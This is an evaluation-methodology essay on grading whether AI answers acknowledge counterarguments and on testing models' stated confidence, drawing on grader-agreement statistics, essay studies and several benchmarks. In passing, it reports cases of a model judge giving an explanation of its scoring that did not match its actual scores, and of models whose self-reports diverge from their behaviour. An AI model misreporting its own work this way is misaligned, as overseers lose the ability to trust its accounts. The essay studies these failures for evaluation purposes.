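A hundred answers are too few to measure agreement precisely. The 95% margin on the kappa of 0.33 is about ±0.35, and with 500 answers it would still be about ±0.16. Adding more answers that probably lack a counterargument makes the check more informative, but the evaluator then has to reweight the results to estimate agreement on the full set. With more than two graders, the usual statistic is *Fleiss' kappa*. For a scale such as the six-level guide, *weighted kappa* counts close grades as partial agreement.

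The invented example is close to a real one. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness, with a kappa of 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 82%, as in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.76. Human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic considers the comparison with human graders a better yardstick than the raw numbers because most pairs fall into one category. It shows that model graders agree with one another more often than people do, but it does not show that they are more accurate.

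For opposing perspectives, Anthropic reports correlations between different graders' overall scores but no agreement figure for individual answers. The correlation is 0.89 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.76 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both are lower than for even-handedness (above 0.99 and 0.86). If each correlation uses one score per tested model, it has only six data points, and the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.3 to 0.99 for the Claude graders and from below zero to 0.97 for the comparison with GPT-5. A correlation also ignores differences in level, so it would be 1 even if one grader flagged twice as many answers as the other for every model.

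GPT-5 and Claude do seem to differ in how readily they flag opposing perspectives. Anthropic couldn't get token probabilities from GPT-5, so it had GPT-5 choose a rating directly on a sample of 250 prompts. To match the two graders, Anthropic lowered Claude's cutoff for opposing perspectives from 0.5 to 0.1, but left the cutoffs for even-handedness and refusals unchanged. A lower cutoff can only add flags, so GPT-5 was presumably flagging many more responses than Claude did at 0.5. The rates of 46% and 35% are therefore specific to one grader and one cutoff, and aren't comparable with results from a different grader.

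The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* says that the two graders' cutoffs can't be matched perfectly. It also reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude marked such pairs down because that response hadn't engaged with the request. Graders using the coding guide are likely to disagree in a similar way unless the instructions clearly distinguish noting disagreement from giving a specific objection.

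### Three other definitions

In ReportLogic, the benchmark for long research reports, graders compare two reports and choose the better one on "Qualifiers & Counterpoints", rather than deciding whether a single report acknowledges counterarguments. In Zhao and colleagues' test, three trained annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 on this dimension with a general definition. Agreement rose to 0.74 when they also had instructions for the specific question and pair of reports, covering what to compare and where to look, with examples of good and bad handling.

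That increase is a good reason to add notes on each question to the coding guide. For the car ban, the notes might list lost trade, access for disabled people and traffic on surrounding roads as objections that would count. The kappas don't apply to a yes/no flag, because they come from choosing the better of two reports, and a report with no counterargument can still win if the other one is worse.

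Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changes that left a report's logic intact would make model graders prefer it. Extra length swayed the graders most consistently, while rewording qualifiers had the weakest effect. An evaluator can test the flag similarly by adding a paragraph of supporting detail or a few empty caveats to an answer and checking whether the grader's "no" changes to "yes".

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates two qualities that other measures often combine when scoring answers to questions people disagree about. *Dispute Awareness* is a yes/no mark for whether an answer recognises that the question is debatable. *Perspective Diversity* measures how much of the debate the answer covers. Each of the 2,941 questions comes with several partial answers, each written from one point of view. On whether birth order influences personality, one partial answer says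 that it has no meaningful effect on broad traits, and another says that firstborns score higher on intelligence.

To calculate Perspective Diversity, the researchers give a small language model the answer under test and measure how well it can then predict each partial answer. Their measure is *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds the words easy to predict:

Perspective Diversity = Σ perplexity(partial answer *i*, given the answer under test)

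Lower is better, because an answer that already covers a viewpoint makes the matching partial answer easier to predict.

A model's Perspective Diversity and Dispute Awareness scores can diverge. Among the twelve models that Xu and colleagues tested, Qwen2 0.5B had the worst Perspective Diversity, but it still recognised the dispute in 79% or 84% of its answers, depending on the grader. Even a very small model can easily say that people disagree, so a flag that accepts this will be "yes" most of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked only tenth on Dispute Awareness with both graders combined, at 86% and 92%. On a sample of 200 questions, replacing the basic prompt with a more detailed one raised its Dispute Awareness from 87% to 98%. Evaluators should therefore publish the answering prompt with the flag rate.

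Xu and colleagues compared both scores with human judgments. Rankings by Perspective Diversity correlated at up to 0.825 with human rankings, and Dispute Awareness matched human labels on up to 80% of answers. Since Dispute Awareness was wrong on at least a fifth of answers, small differences between models on it mean little. Perspective Diversity may also partly reflect length, because ranking the twelve models by average answer length gives almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). This isn't necessarily a fault in the measure, since longer answers have room for more viewpoints, but comparing answers of similar length would help separate the effect of length from the range of viewpoints.

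Neither score is quite a counterargument flag, because an answer can do well on both without taking a position. Xu and colleagues also warn that Dispute Awareness could encourage models to present settled facts as open debates.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) combines hedging and counterarguments in one criterion. In the study, chatbots tried to change people's views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. One of these, "hedging and tradeoffs", applied if the chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or limits, or if it presented real tradeoffs as tradeoffs and not only as arguments for its side.

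A research assistant reviewed 100 of the conversations. For "hedging and tradeoffs", the weighted kappa between the research assistant and GPT-5.2 was 0.215 and the correlation was 0.114, both the lowest of the ten strategies. The paper reports a p-value of 0.032 for this correlation, but a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero with only 100 conversations. For calls to action, such as urging someone to phone a representative, the weighted kappa was 0.940.

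Chen and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the assistant had given more weight to expressions of uncertainty, while GPT-5.2 had focused on tradeoffs and had also counted "if A, then B" arguments that supported the chatbot's own side. They consider both readings reasonable and attribute the disagreement to interpretation, not error. However, this ambiguity makes the rating hard to use. Conversations rated higher for "hedging and tradeoffs" changed people's views less, but the ratings don't separate the effects of expressing doubt from those of discussing tradeoffs. Anthropic's criterion also combines uncertainty, caveats and opposing arguments in one scale. Asking separately about expressions of doubt and specific objections would avoid the problem with little extra work.

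### Comparing a self-set flag with a graded one

A self-set flag takes almost no effort to collect because the answering model fills it in. The evaluator can test whether it can replace a graded flag by giving the model and the graders the same coding guide and comparing their marks on the same answers. The model should set its flag in a separate call after it has answered, because a request in the original prompt may lead it to add a counterargument just to justify a "yes". The evaluator can check for this effect by grading a second set of answers collected without any mention of the flag.

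Suppose a model and a human grader mark 100 answers:

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 58 | 37 |
| Model: no | 2 | 3 |

The model's flags match the grader's on 61 answers, but kappa is only 0.05. The model answered "yes" for 37 of the 40 answers where the grader found no counterargument, so its "yes" adds almost no information. Before attributing the disagreement to the model, the evaluator should check how well two human graders agree on the same answers, since some of the 37 may be borderline.

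The answering model might have an advantage over an outside grader if it has information about its own answer that isn't in the text. A model's statements about itself are called *self-report*, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict criterion from Song and colleagues, under which self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outside observer could work out, or takes fewer resources. In their tests, models predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than another model with equivalent knowledge did. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing several studies as evidence of real self-knowledge. In one, models learned to predict properties of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give a sycophantic response, well above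 chance.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested for such an advantage in judging correctness, not counterarguments. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right. Using the stronger model as the judge mattered more than using the model that wrote the answer. The same design would work for the flag. If a second model that reads the answer matches human graders as well as the answering model does, the self-set flag adds nothing.

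Most of this research concerns hidden states or future behaviour. A counterargument flag should be easier to report correctly because the model only has to read its own answer, so poor introspection doesn't prove that a model will get the flag wrong. It could still do so if it relies on a general idea of how it behaves instead of checking the answer.

Evidence suggests that such general self-descriptions are unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models 300 questionnaire items about behaviours such as refusing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers, then compared their answers with ratings of 2,500 samples of their actual behaviour by 151 people and a group of model graders. The people and the model graders agreed moderately well (an average correlation of 0.51), but the models' self-reports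 barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18). Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. The questionnaire covered general tendencies, so a model might do better when judging a specific answer.

Contreras also found that, on the factor he calls responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference remained after controlling for length and formatting. A self-set flag could therefore match a model grader's mark when human readers would disagree with both, so at least some of the reference marks should come from people.

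An evaluator can also ask for the flag before the model answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model to estimate the chance that its answer to a question will be correct, then compares this estimate with the model's accuracy over separately sampled answers. For the flag, the model would estimate the chance that its answer will contain a specific objection. If it says 90% and graders find one in only two of ten sampled answers, it predicts its own behavior poorly.

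Training might improve self-set flags. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses two-turn examples in which a model gives a true or false answer to a factual question, then reports whether the answer was true. To adapt this for counterarguments, an evaluator would ask in the second turn whether the answer gave a reason against its own position, and use human graders' marks as the training labels. The evaluator would need to test the trained model on new topics and with graders who took no part in the labelling, because the model might have learned which topics usually get a "yes" without learning to check its answer.

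## Testing whether the fields reflect better reasoning

Evaluators usually hope that a "yes" in the counterargument flag means the answer is better reasoned. Writing researchers have long asked whether student essays that acknowledge counterarguments are better reasoned, and their results suggest that the connection is weak.

### What student essays show

Stapleton and Wu (2015), in *Assessing the quality of arguments in students' persuasive writing*, studied essays by 125 high school students in Hong Kong. The students followed a modified version of Toulmin's model with claims, counterarguments and rebuttals, where a rebuttal is a reply to a counterargument rather than what Toulmin meant by the word. Stapleton and Wu selected six essays with exemplary structure and had 46 doctoral students rate the 20 most common reasons across all 125 essays. Judged by those ratings, the six essays contained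 several kinds of inadequate reasoning. Stapleton, in *Focusing on the quality of reasoning in students' persuasive writing*, lists relevance, accuracy and structural logic among the things that checking for the right elements can miss. The six essays show that a well-structured essay can contain weak reasoning, but because they were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

*Argumentative writing behavior of graduate EFL learners* gives a rough idea of how often essays with counterarguments and rebuttals are well reasoned. In this study, 150 Iranian graduate students of English teaching had 50 minutes to argue whether Iran poses a serious threat to the United States. Two raters graded the essays, and the researchers then examined the reasoning in the 40 with the highest grades. Of these, 20 had no counterargument, 12 had a counterargument but no rebuttal, and 8 had both. Writers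 gave several mostly acceptable reasons for their own claim in 4 of the 20, 3 of the 12, and 1 of the 8. None of the 8 essays with a rebuttal gave sound reasons for it. The groups are too small to compare precisely, but there is no sign that the essays with counterarguments or rebuttals were better reasoned.

Across all 150 essays, grades rose with the number of counterarguments (correlation 0.24) and rebuttals (0.28), but they correlated more strongly with ordinary supporting evidence (0.47). The results for counterarguments and rebuttals are partly circular, because the raters' criteria included whether an essay presented opposing views.

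Crossley, Tian and Wan (2022), in *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, found almost no relationship between an essay's grade and its counterarguments or rebuttals, each of which had a correlation of only 0.04 with the grade. Trained raters graded 298 timed essays by first-year students at an American university, using a standard 1-to-6 rubric for the SAT, a college entrance test. But both features were very rare, with only about 18 counterarguments in all the essays. If one essay in twenty contains a counterargument and those essays score half a standard deviation higher, the correlation is still only about 0.11. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit.

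In *Investigating critical thinking in the argumentative writing of undergraduate English majors*, Liu (2014) addressed the rarity of counterarguments by teaching students at a Chinese university to write them. After 12 weeks, these students' average number of counterarguments per essay had risen from 0.06 to 0.98, and their average grade from 12.65 to 14.92 out of 20. The average grade of a control group that had ordinary writing lessons rose from 12.45 to 13.11.

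| Study | Essays | Counterarguments and grade | Rebuttals and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate EFL learners | 150 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Crossley and colleagues | 298 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Liu, taught group | 63 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Liu, control group | 62 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The control group's figures are weak evidence, because only two of its essays contained a counterargument or rebuttal. Liu points out that those two averaged 13.94, well above the group's average of 12.45 before the lessons. Their advantage over the group's later average of 13.11 is roughly half as large.

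The 0.65 correlation for rebuttals is the best evidence here that replying to an objection matters more than raising one, and it supports grading the two separately. But rebuttals may not have caused the higher grades, since students who learned the most from the course may also have improved in other ways. The essay grades used in all these correlations also depend on language and organisation, not just reasoning.

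### What a model judge can miss

Grading the quality of counterarguments takes much longer than checking whether they are present, so evaluators will be tempted to have a model do it. Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) tested model grading at a Swedish university in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*. Master's students chose one of four theses, such as "Humans are born with an innate capacity for language", and had a language model argue for it. They then wrote a counterargument of at least 300 words without AI help. The researchers excluded one text that a student admitted was AI-written, leaving 35. A teacher, two fellow students and six models scored each text from 1 to 5 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references.

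Adewumi and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the models generally agree with people. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is similar to weighted kappa but works better when most ratings fall into one category. Agreement with the teacher was 0.33 for five of the models and 0.17 for LLaMA 4 Maverick, compared with 1 and 0.83 for the two sets of student reviews.

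Even those numbers are hard to interpret. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, yet in one of the two texts the paper presents in detail, the first student reviewer and the teacher gave different scores on four of the six criteria. It is also odd that five models got exactly 0.33 when their average scores for logic ranged from 3 to 4.8. The researchers may have calculated agreement from summary scores for each criterion. If so, the figures are weak evidence of agreement on individual texts.

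The scores ChatGPT 5.1 Instant gave for focus, logic, style and correctness each averaged exactly 3, overall and within each of the two most popular topics. It seems to have given nearly every text the same score on those criteria, so these scores would be useless for telling good counterarguments from bad ones.

The models made specific errors on the other text that the paper presents in detail. The text cited no sources, and the teacher gave it 1 for references, but LLaMA gave it 4. Gemini 3 Thinking marked it down for being too short, although the teacher counted 317 words. According to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's explanation, it scored content by word count and references by looking for years or links. The teacher also noticed that the student attacked the phrase "too little", which had no basis in the original argument. None of the models' published comments mention this, and DeepSeek V3.1's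 comments describe the text as effectively challenging the original position. This kind of oversight matters most for a counterargument flag, because an objection to something nobody argued can still look well written.

The study can't show whether including a counterargument improves reasoning, since every text was a counterargument and there was no comparison group.

### Comparing settled and contested questions

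The cheapest test is to see whether the flag depends on the question. An evaluator collects settled questions, where the evidence fixes the answer, and contested ones, and calculates how often the answers to each kind get a "yes". The *likelihood ratio* is

LR = P(flag | contested) / P(flag | settled)

If the flag is "yes" on 90% of contested questions and 85% of settled ones, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06. In an even mix of the two kinds, a "yes" would raise the chance that a question is contested from 50% to only 51.4%. Such a flag is almost useless for telling the two kinds apart, because the model adds an objection to nearly every answer. If the rates were 80% and 10%, the ratio would be 8 and the chance would rise to 89%.

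With 200 questions of each kind, the 95% interval around the ratio of 1.06 is about 0.98 to 1.14. This interval is narrow enough to show that a flag is nearly useless for this purpose.

Before discarding the flag, it is worth looking at the levels from the coding guide, which may contain information that the yes/no mark hides. Suppose the answers break down like this:

| | Objection left unanswered | Objection answered or acted on | No specific objection |
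|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Settled questions | 5% | 80% | 15% |

The yes/no ratio is still 1.06, but the ratio for unanswered objections is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. This model raises objections everywhere but leaves them unanswered mainly where the matter is open, which is sensible.

A high ratio doesn't prove good reasoning either. A model could learn to raise objections on political topics and not on scientific ones, without considering the evidence on any particular question. The test set should therefore include settled questions on heated topics, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, and contested questions on topics few people feel strongly about, such as why several Bronze Age states collapsed around 1200 BC. Settled questions with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about Venus and Mercury, need their own category because raising the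 obvious objection may help the reader.

### When acknowledging the other side makes an answer worse

*False balance* means presenting a weak position as a serious rival to a well-supported one. Suppose a model is asked whether vaccines cause autism and answers, "No, large studies have found no link, although some parents noticed symptoms soon after a vaccination." This gets a "yes" because it contains a specific objection, but it leaves the reader with an unexplained reason to doubt a correct answer. Adding that children receive several vaccines at around the age when symptoms usually become noticeable would explain the timing.

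A scoring rule that gives credit for every "yes" would reward both versions. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem with hedging by making the pass rule depend on the evidence. In its benchmark, models have to say where a political party stands on a policy, across 485 party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The researchers start with a clear passage about the party's position, then leave it unchanged, make it vague, contradict it with another passage or remove it. In two other conditions, they surround the clear passage with irrelevant ones or replace it with a clear statement of the opposite position.

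Three model judges first answer a factual question about each response: does it contain expressions of doubt, ambiguity or hedging? The researchers then apply this rule:

| Evidence supplied | The response passes on hedging if |
|---|---|
| Clear, including the versions with irrelevant passages or a reversed position | It doesn't hedge |
| Vague or contradictory | It hedges |
| None | They don't score hedging |

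The rule for taking a definite position also depends on the evidence. A firm answer passes when the evidence is clear and fails when the evidence is vague, contradictory or missing. Peters and colleagues don't score hedging when evidence is missing, because there is nothing to hedge about. The response should instead say that the information isn't there.

On the German questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash scored an average of 97% across all the criteria when the evidence was clear, 86% when there was none, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. When the evidence was vague, only 61% of responses pointed out its limits. A single hedging rate would hide this pattern, because it would combine responses that should have hedged with responses that shouldn't have.

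When there was no evidence, Claude and Qwen almost always acknowledged this, but then often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, so answering from memory did little damage to accuracy. But it shows that a model can acknowledge a problem with its answer and then ignore it, and the same could happen with a counterargument.

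The benchmark is a limited guide to false balance because it scores hedging but not counterarguments, and a clear passage establishes only what a party wants, not whether the party is right. Peters and colleagues didn't compare the judges' assessments with people's. Their prompt also told the judges whether the evidence settled the party's position, which could have influenced their assessments of the response.

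An evaluator can grade the objection first and then decide whether it should count in the answer's favour. On a settled question, an answer would pass if it raised no objections or properly answered any it raised, and fail otherwise. On a contested question, it would need at least one specific objection. People who haven't seen the answers must label the questions "settled" or "contested", because an answer full of objections may persuade them that a question is contested.

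### Rating the objection blind

A model can raise poor objections and still pass the test on settled and contested questions. On the car ban, it might mention that some drivers would be annoyed but not that some disabled people can't reach the centre without a car. Detecting this requires raters who know the topic. For each flagged answer, they should judge whether the objection is the strongest available and whether the answer deals with it.

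Raters need a reference list to judge whether an objection is the "strongest available." Before anyone reads the answers, a few people who hold the opposite view write down their best objections, and others rank them. Raters then match each objection in an answer to the list. If an answer contains a better objection than any on the list, raters add it and recheck the earlier answers.

Stapleton and Wu's raters judged each common reason once instead of judging every essay from scratch, and the same method would save a lot of work here. Models tend to raise the same few objections, so an evaluator could have experts rate perhaps 20 distinct objections per topic and apply those ratings to hundreds of answers. Raters would still have to read each reply in context, because a sound general point may not answer the specific objection. They should also check that the objection addresses what the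 answer claims, which would have caught the "too little" mistake.

Stapleton and Wu's scoring rubric also gives most of the credit for reasons. According to *Argumentative writing behavior of graduate EFL learners*, an essay can earn up to 10 points for stating a counterargument and 10 for stating a rebuttal, but up to 25 for the reasons behind each.

To find out whether flagged answers contain better reasoning in general, the evaluator needs a separate rating of the reasoning that doesn't reward counterarguments. The evaluator can cut the objection and any reply from the flagged answers, edit the remaining text so the cuts don't show, and mix these answers with unflagged answers to the same questions. Raters who don't know which is which then score how well the remaining reasons support the conclusion. Similar scores would mean that the flag doesn't predict the quality of the rest of the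 reasoning. The comparison should use answers of similar length after the cuts, since raters often favour longer ones.

### Removing the objection from the reasoning

Blind raters can judge whether an objection is good, but not whether it affected the model's answer. The order of the text sometimes shows that it didn't. A language model writes from left to right, so an objection that comes after the conclusion can't have influenced it. The Venus record gives the answer "Venus" before mentioning Mercury's distance from the Sun. Unless that point came up in earlier reasoning, it didn't affect the answer.

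An objection that comes before the conclusion might have mattered, and an evaluator can find out by editing it. This requires a model that can continue from altered reasoning, which is easy with open-weight models but often impossible with commercial ones. The steps are:

1. Save the reasoning up to the point just before the conclusion.
2. Make several versions: one unchanged, one without the objection, one with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place, and one with a much stronger objection.
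3. Have the model continue from each version many times, and record its conclusion and stated confidence.
4. Compare the edited versions with the unchanged one.

The unchanged version is necessary because a model may reach different conclusions from identical text. Suppose it recommends the car ban in 70 of 100 continuations from the unchanged reasoning, 72 with the objection removed and 41 with a stronger objection. The original objection had little or no measurable effect, but the model responded to a stronger one. With 100 runs per version, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares near 70% is about 13 points, so chance could easily explain the 2-point difference. To generalize about the model, the evaluator should repeat the test on many questions instead of adding more runs on one.

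If the model's answer stays the same after an objection is removed, that doesn't prove the model ignored the objection in its reasoning. The model might have recommended the ban either way, or it might raise the objection again when it continues. Most importantly, an objection that the model considered and correctly rejected shouldn't change the conclusion. When the model has answered an objection, a better test is to keep the objection and delete the reply. If the model relied on the reply, it should become less confident, change its conclusion or write a new reply. A stricter test is to keep the reply but make it obviously wrong. A model that still reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence probably wasn't relying on the reply.

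If the conclusion changes, that shows only that the edited reasoning had some influence on it. The change may partly reflect how the model handles text it wouldn't have written itself, so the neutral replacement is a useful control.

These tests are necessary because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. In a small example from the essay study, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's explanation listed a neutral 3 for every criterion that needed human judgement, including focus, logic and style, but in both published cases the model had given those three criteria a 4. The explanation was also word for word the same for both texts, which were very different. Adewumi and colleagues recommend checking whether a model judge's reasoning is logical as well as looking at its scores, but this example shows that the written reasoning also needs to be checked for accuracy.

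A listed objection therefore proves that the model can produce it in response to the question. This is useful because a reader can evaluate the objection even if the model didn't use it in reaching its answer. But only an intervention like the ones above can support the claim that the model did use it.

### Stated confidence and the quality of reasoning

Confidence might also indicate how well a model reasons. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, using debates about student essays. For each essay and grading criterion, one copy of GPT-4o-mini (the advocate) argued for the essay's strengths, and another (the skeptic) replied with its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then scored each argument from 1 to 3 on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence from the essay. An argument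 with a severe flaw, such as invented evidence, got a total of zero.

The researchers measured the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words), not stated confidence. They calculated many statistics for different parts of each argument, such as the average over the whole text or the spread over the first three tokens, and compared them with the judge's scores. The table gives the best result for each role on the two essay sets. The first two numeric columns are rank correlations, and the last is the AUROC for detecting severe flaws.

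| | Total score | Justification | Severe flaws (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate, set 7 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Advocate, set 8 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Skeptic, set 7 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Skeptic, set 8 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The correlations are modest and probably somewhat too high, because Keramati and colleagues report only the best of many statistics in each case. The title's emphasis on early tokens is also a little too strong, since statistics for the whole text or its second half predicted the advocate's scores best on set 7. Three tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so where early tokens did best, their statistics may reflect how familiar the essay looked or how the model tends to open an argument. The severe-flaw results for the advocate are more promising and might help choose which arguments a person should check.

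Token probabilities were a weaker signal for the skeptic, whose job is closest to writing a counterargument. If that holds for other models and tasks, token probabilities will be least useful for judging the objections.

None of this can be assumed to carry over to stated confidence, which often differs from token probabilities, as Kumaran's results showed. To test it directly, an evaluator can collect stated confidence in a separate call and have blind raters score the reasoning. On questions with an answer key, the comparison has to be made separately for correct and wrong answers. This invented example shows why:

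| | Answers | Average confidence | Average reasoning score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 90% | 4 |
| Wrong | 40 | 70% | 2 |

Across all 100 answers, higher confidence goes with better reasoning. But if confidence is unrelated to the reasoning score within each row, it only helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. It can't be used to identify a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, or a wrong one that came from a careful argument with one false premise. As with the flag, raters should score the reasoning without seeing the answer key.

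## Checking both fields on questions without an agreed answer

Suppose a model says it is 80% confident that eating meat is wrong. On ethical, political and philosophical questions like this one, nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, so the Brier score, ECE and AUROC don't apply.

The 80 could still mean something an evaluator can check. It could be a forecast of how many experts would agree, the chance that the model would take the same position if someone reworded the question, or an estimate of how well the position would survive objections. The prompt should specify one of these, for example with "What percentage of moral philosophers would accept this claim?"

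Other checks compare the model's numbers with one another, so they need no outside standard. They can show that some of the numbers must be wrong, but not that any of them is right.

### Claims, negations and cases

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. The simplest check is to ask for the probability of a claim and of its negation in separate calls and see whether they add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation, someone who trusted both numbers would pay up to $1.30 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

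*Beyond Calibration* ran this check on 480 pairs of questions. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model running without reasoning, gave probabilities for each claim and its negation whose sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. The sum was within 0.1 of 1 for most pairs but much further off for the rest. In 57 pairs, the model put both probabilities on the same side of 50%, so a program that accepts anything above 50% would have accepted both the claim and its negation or rejected both.

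Two adjustments make the check fairer. The first is to ask each question twice, which shows how large a miss random variation alone would cause. The second is to compare models only on pairs where they give similar probabilities, because a model that answers near 0% or 100% has less room to miss.

On contested questions, the evaluator has to make sure the second claim is the negation of the first. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" could both be false if the city is free to do either, so confidences that total less than 100% aren't necessarily a mistake. "It is not the case that the city should ban cars" is clumsier but is the correct negation. Passing the check also proves little, since a model that gives 50% to every claim and every negation passes.

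A harder check splits a claim into cases. If *Z* is something that may or may not be true, then

P(claim) = P(Z) × P(claim if Z) + P(not Z) × P(claim if not Z)

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models this way. One of his questions is whether a textile plant will close, given reports from sources that may be careful or careless. Based on the records, one source has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. A model can give different numbers and still be coherent, as long as its direct estimate of the overall chance matches the one calculated from its other estimates.

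All seven models did well on simple totals, with a median miss of 0.02 or less. They differed more on the harder check. Direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the models' own sums. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst on items that combined several linked claims and described probabilities only in words such as "usually". Its average gap on those items was equivalent to about 19 points near 50%, roughly twice its gap on similar items that gave numbers. Contested questions seldom come with numbers, so models may find them even harder.

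Potash's items have exact answers, which let him test whether incoherence is a sign of error. Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the sum went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this is inevitable, because two estimates that disagree can't both be right. The evaluator still shouldn't automatically replace the direct answer with the sum, because when the two were far apart, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

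The same method can test whether stated confidence accounts for a counterargument. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a car ban would benefit the city overall, and its answer mentions that shops might lose trade. In separate calls, it gives a 30% chance that shops will lose trade, and puts its confidence in the ban at 40% if they do and 80% if they don't. Together, these answers imply an overall confidence of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 68%, so the model didn't account for the objection when it stated 80%. If it had given 80% in both cases, its numbers would be coherent, but they would imply that the objection makes no difference to its position.

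### Rewording the question

A model's confidence in a contested claim shouldn't depend on whether the prompt says "What is the probability that" or "How likely is it that". To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator can phrase each question in at least three ways and ask each version several times. If confidence varies no more between versions than between repeats of the same version, the wording doesn't matter.

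Rewording also helps to interpret a failed coherence check. If a model's direct answer exceeds its own sum by 8, 7 and 9 points in three wordings, the inconsistency is stable. If the differences are +10, −12 and +2, they average zero, and the model is merely erratic. Potash separates the two across many items with this estimate:

persistent gap² = average of (each item's mean gap)² − (variance between wordings) / 3

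GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to about 6 points near 50%. After the correction, GLM's persistent gap was less than half Gemini's, which suggests that averaging over several wordings would help GLM more. The intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain.

The different wordings of a question must mean the same thing. Replacing "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants" changes the question's tone and hints at the views of the person asking it. The effect of such changes is worth testing separately. People on both sides of the issue should confirm that the ordinary paraphrases are equivalent.

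### Forecasts and expert opinion

Contested questions often depend partly on forecasts. Whether a city should ban cars depends on values, but "Will sales in the city centre be lower a year after the ban begins?" will have an answer. The evaluator can collect the model's probability now and calculate a Brier score later, if the event happens after the model's training data ends. Until then, the evaluator can compare the probability with human forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) has models rate probabilities on a labelled scale from 1 to 10 so that it can compare them with aggregated human forecasts. Good forecasts make a model's factual premises more credible, but they don't show how to weigh clean air against lost trade.

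Expert surveys can test whether a model recognises disagreement. This invented example separates a model's forecast of expert opinion from its confidence in its own position:

| Claim | Experts who agree | Model's forecast of expert agreement | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 90% |

The model's forecasts are off by only 5 points on each claim. Its 90% confidence in claim B isn't necessarily an error, since many of the experts in the 55% may be just as sure. But across many claims, we expect a model to be less confident where experts are more evenly split, and a rank correlation can test this. Published surveys may be in a model's training data, so a new survey is a better test. The evaluator also has to decide who counts as an expert, which is difficult on a question such as abortion.

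Coherence checks can't replace a survey. *Beyond Calibration* included 100 people's labels for each of its sentence pairs, which show how much people disagreed about each pair. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, was no less coherent on the pairs that people disagreed about more.

### Having opponents check the flag

People who hold the opposing view may be best placed to check the counterargument flag on a contested question. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans, recorded their positions on contested issues such as abortion and gun control, and had them rate model answers. Some answers gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging tradeoffs. Approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides on average. It was less than 10% below approval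 of answers that argued only for the rater's own side.

People who disagree about an issue can often agree on what makes an acceptable answer, so a panel from both sides is practical. But general approval isn't a substitute for the flag. Ratings of fairness, bias and whether an answer included the rater's view all correlated strongly with approval, so people who like an answer may say it represents them even if it leaves out their best argument. It would help if the evaluator gave opponents a narrower task, such as copying out the sentence that states their objection and saying whether they would put it that way themselves. The balanced answers would get the code "no position", because they don't argue for either side.

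### Why confidence shouldn't drift in a known direction

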